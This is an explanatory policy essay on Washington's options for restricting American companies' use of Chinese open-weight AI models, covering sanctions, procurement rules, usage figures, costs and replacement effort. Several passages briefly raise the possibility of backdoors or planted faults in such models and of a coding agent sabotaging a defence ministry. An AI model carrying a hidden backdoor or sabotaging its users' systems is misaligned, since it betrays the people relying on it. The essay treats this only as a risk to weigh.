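Sanctions on Chinese developers restrict the use of their open-weight models less than they might appear to. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods, software and technology without a licence. A source told Axios that listing the Chinese developers would effectively cut off American access to them. That could be true of paid services and contracts, but a company that downloads free weights exports nothing to the developer. Zhipu is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and American companies still use its models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

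### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived a debate the Trump administration had already had. Axios reported on 20 July that in 2025 officials had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models, and issuing an executive order to make American hosts liable for security breaches. Officials had also drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models.

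Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026, some of those colleagues had left, and officials who saw Chinese models as a security threat had gained influence.

People familiar with the new discussions described an approach that stops short of a ban. One called it "slower and more durable" and mentioned purchasing rules, the threat of sanctions and public pressure on companies that use the models. Another described a campaign to draw attention to possible backdoors.

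OpenAI's Dean Ball had predicted much the same approach. He called it FUD, for "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Even without a rule against Qwen, a bank's lawyers can advise against it because they think a regulator might object later. The bank then pays more for an American model, and the government doesn't have to show that Qwen was dangerous.

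Ball warned that if officials frightened the largest cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". Some might use the developer's own API and send their prompts to China, which is the risk that governments most agree on. Regulation through uncertainty also affects banks and other regulated companies most, though they tend to have good security teams, and affects small companies that nobody monitors least.

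OpenAI sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it would gain from a ban. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source told Axios that these companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Their commercial interest is a good reason to ask for published evidence, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

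### What the government has done since

The main restriction that has followed is the exclusion of DeepSeek from civilian agencies. DHS signed that order four days after the Axios story but did not make it public until October. The White House's voluntary testing framework does not restrict Chinese models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

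Two later measures targeted model developers rather than users. The security agencies' September advisory was about the copying of American models. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through foreign data centres, Mint reported. The rule could slow the development of the next Kimi or Qwen model, but it would not affect weights that are already public.

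The newest idea is compulsory disclosure. On 18 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The report, which Hindustan Times published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes the plan as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

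Disclosure, like an AI bill of materials, would help trace affected products if someone found a backdoor. But a notice on a website doesn't distinguish between a model that sorts restaurant reviews and one that writes a bank's software, so if the purpose is to embarrass companies, the two uses will look equally bad.

### How widely American companies use the models

Nobody knows how many American companies use Chinese models, because a download creates no contract or invoice. The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models. Uren reports that 60% of its American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to CNBC figures quoted in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of the tokens used by American companies every week since 8 February,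 with a peak of 46%.

The House committees warn that such figures could greatly understate use, because they leave out models that companies run themselves. The figures could also overstate it, because OpenRouter appeals to developers who compare models and prices, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic aren't counted. The figures are good evidence that Chinese models are popular with these developers, but a poor measure of use across the economy.

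According to Bot Mutiny, the committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year. But downloads don't measure how much a model is used, because one download might serve millions of customers and another might be a student's experiment.

Airbnb is one of the three companies that the committees examined. Its Qwen systems handle tens of thousands of support conversations a day, yet it told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". Both can be true, since a large company may use AI for many other jobs. Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility" that proprietary ones did not.

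DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Some of the 25 may therefore be used only in small projects that DoorDash could easily give up.

The federal government has used a Chinese model too. Reuters reported in September that a government website used one from Alibaba to help people search proposed federal regulations. The DHS order would not have prevented this, because it names only DeepSeek.

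### What the price comparisons leave out

American models accessed through an API can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the House committees. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek charges $0.87 for a million output tokens from V4 Pro, while Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5, about 57 times as much.

These comparisons exaggerate what a typical buyer would save. Fable 5 is one of the most capable and expensive models, and a company happy with V4 Pro could probably use a cheaper American one. In CAISI's cost comparison, V4 Pro was cheaper on most benchmarks but not all. Coinbase's chief executive said that using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half, even as it used far more tokens. That saving is large but much smaller than a factor of 30.

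The House comparison also leaves out the cost of local deployment, which matters most to a government. An agency banned from using DeepSeek's service can't buy tokens at DeepSeek's price. It has to pay another host, or run its own hardware and pay for electricity, maintenance and staff.

The published files of Kimi K2.5 take up roughly 600 gigabytes, and the chips also need memory for the text they are processing, so sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each would be a reasonable set-up. At $2 an hour per chip, they cost $768 a day, whether or not anyone is using them. The table compares this with the two API prices. It leaves out input charges and staff costs, and assumes the chips can keep up with demand.

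| Output per day | DeepSeek V4 Pro through its API | A model of Kimi's size on rented chips | Claude Fable 5 through its API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $1.74 | $768 | $100 |
| 20 million tokens | $17.40 | $768 | $1,000 |
| 200 million tokens | $174 | $768 | $10,000 |

An office producing two million tokens a day would save money by switching to even the most expensive American model, but at 200 million tokens the same switch would cost over $9,000 a day. A ban on the weights would therefore cost heavy users the most, unless a cheaper American model could do the work. Smaller users are usually better off with third-party hosting than with their own machines, because many customers share the chips and each pays only for what it uses.

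### Replacing a model

DoorDash told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model that is part of a larger system, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. Changing the model is quick, but a company needs more time to redo what it adapted to the old one, such as its instructions, its extra training and the checks that catch the model's usual mistakes. The company then has to test the new system before customers use it.

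The disruption from a ban depends heavily on how much notice a government gives. With six months' warning, DoorDash could keep its current model running while it prepared a replacement. If a ban took effect at once, DoorDash would have to switch the system off or break the law. Cursor, which plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese models, has an unusual advantage because its owner, SpaceX, develops its own models.

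Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, told the Global Times that the DeepSeek order would greatly increase AI costs for American agencies and contractors. He gave no figures, and the order doesn't stop agencies and contractors from using other cheap models, including Chinese ones. A wider ban could also provoke retaliation. China's commerce ministry responded to the order by promising "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China's interests.

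### Dependence on the next release

The House committees argue that Beijing wants foreign companies to become dependent on Chinese models. They point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this approach with Huawei's telecommunications strategy, because China gives away the weights and sells the technology around them.

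Some newer licences already require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a company that built its product on a free model may have to pay for the next version. In October 2026, Beijing proposed limits on exports of certain advanced models, Boston 25 News reported. The following month, Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship model private.

But nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Airbnb's summaries would continue even if Alibaba never published another model, whereas a customer of Alibaba's API could lose access overnight. New licence terms normally apply to new releases, not to files a company already has under the old terms.

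The risk for a company is losing access to improvements. For summarising support calls, an old model may be good enough for years. A coding model usually becomes outdated sooner, although Cursor used the same Kimi K2.5 weights for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. This dependence is milder than dependence on network equipment that needs its maker's updates, and it develops slowly enough for a company to plan a change.

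Beijing's proposal also weakens the case for banning the models to prevent dependence. If China stops exporting its best models, American companies will have to find other suppliers for new models anyway. A ban would force them to switch sooner and to give up old models that still work. The proposal is a much better argument for ensuring that alternatives are available.

### American open-weight alternatives

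American companies publish open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Uren writes that they are "just not as good as the Chinese ones". In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. But a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, and an office that only needs summaries might not notice them.

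America's closed models are much stronger than Chinese ones, and by late November 2026 their lead was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index of ability, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A recent change in the index's method accounts for some of the gap. Tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation may also be slowing Chinese developers.

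A buyer that can use a closed American service would therefore lose little capability by giving up Chinese models, though it might pay more. But a ministry with a disconnected network needs weights it can run itself, unless a closed developer agrees to install a model there. The most sensitive systems thus have the best reason to exclude Chinese models but may have fewer good replacements.

The House committees want a national programme to improve American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing facilities, buy the resulting models for its own use, and perhaps hold a competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Developers would also get lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren supports the programme but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against that access, which would let American competitors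 distil their models.

Congress has also considered a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The publicity would help buyers most if it included test results for both countries' models.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models overlap hugely. If the government banned Chinese models before American alternatives had caught up, many companies would have to buy from a few developers of closed models, which would have less reason to keep their prices low.

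### A ban for sensitive systems or for the whole economy

Even the House committees have not recommended a general ban. They would exclude Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee, their chairmen wrote that safeguards should suit "sensitive and high-risk applications".

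A simple calculation supports this narrower approach. Excluding a model from a particular use is worthwhile if p × H > C, where p is the yearly chance of a harmful failure that exclusion would prevent, H is the cost of that failure, and C is the extra yearly cost of using another model. If replacing a Chinese coding agent would cost a defence ministry $500,000 a year and successful sabotage would cost it $1 billion, exclusion is worthwhile when the yearly chance of sabotage is above 1 in 2,000. If replacing a model would cost a travel company $2 million a year and the possible loss is $20 million, the yearly chance would have to be above 1 in 10.

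These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of p. But a hostile state has much more reason to sabotage a defence ministry than a travel company, so p is probably also higher where H is higher. A government could reasonably exclude Chinese models from the ministry's network without believing that most companies are in danger.

The best argument for a wider rule is that companies don't pay for all the damage their mistakes cause. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. If a faulty model helped to cause a blackout, the power company would pay for only part of the damage. That is a good reason to extend the exclusion to the systems that control power and water, but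 it hardly applies to an assistant that answers questions about holiday bookings.

Even a poorly enforced economy-wide ban would have some effect. If Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering Chinese models, many customers would switch to other models rather than run the Chinese ones on their own machines, so a single planted fault would reach fewer American systems. But criminals would keep their copies, and The Decoder expects a ban to do little about the cybersecurity threats from open models. It also points out that defenders use these models. Under a general ban, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

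A ban confined to government also has to distinguish between uses. The website that used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations worked with public documents, and users could open any result and read the original. The committees' proposal would probably require the government to replace that model unless it granted a waiver, while a ban limited to sensitive systems would leave it in place. Replacing it would add little security, and the money would be better spent in an office where a model writes code or handles confidential files.
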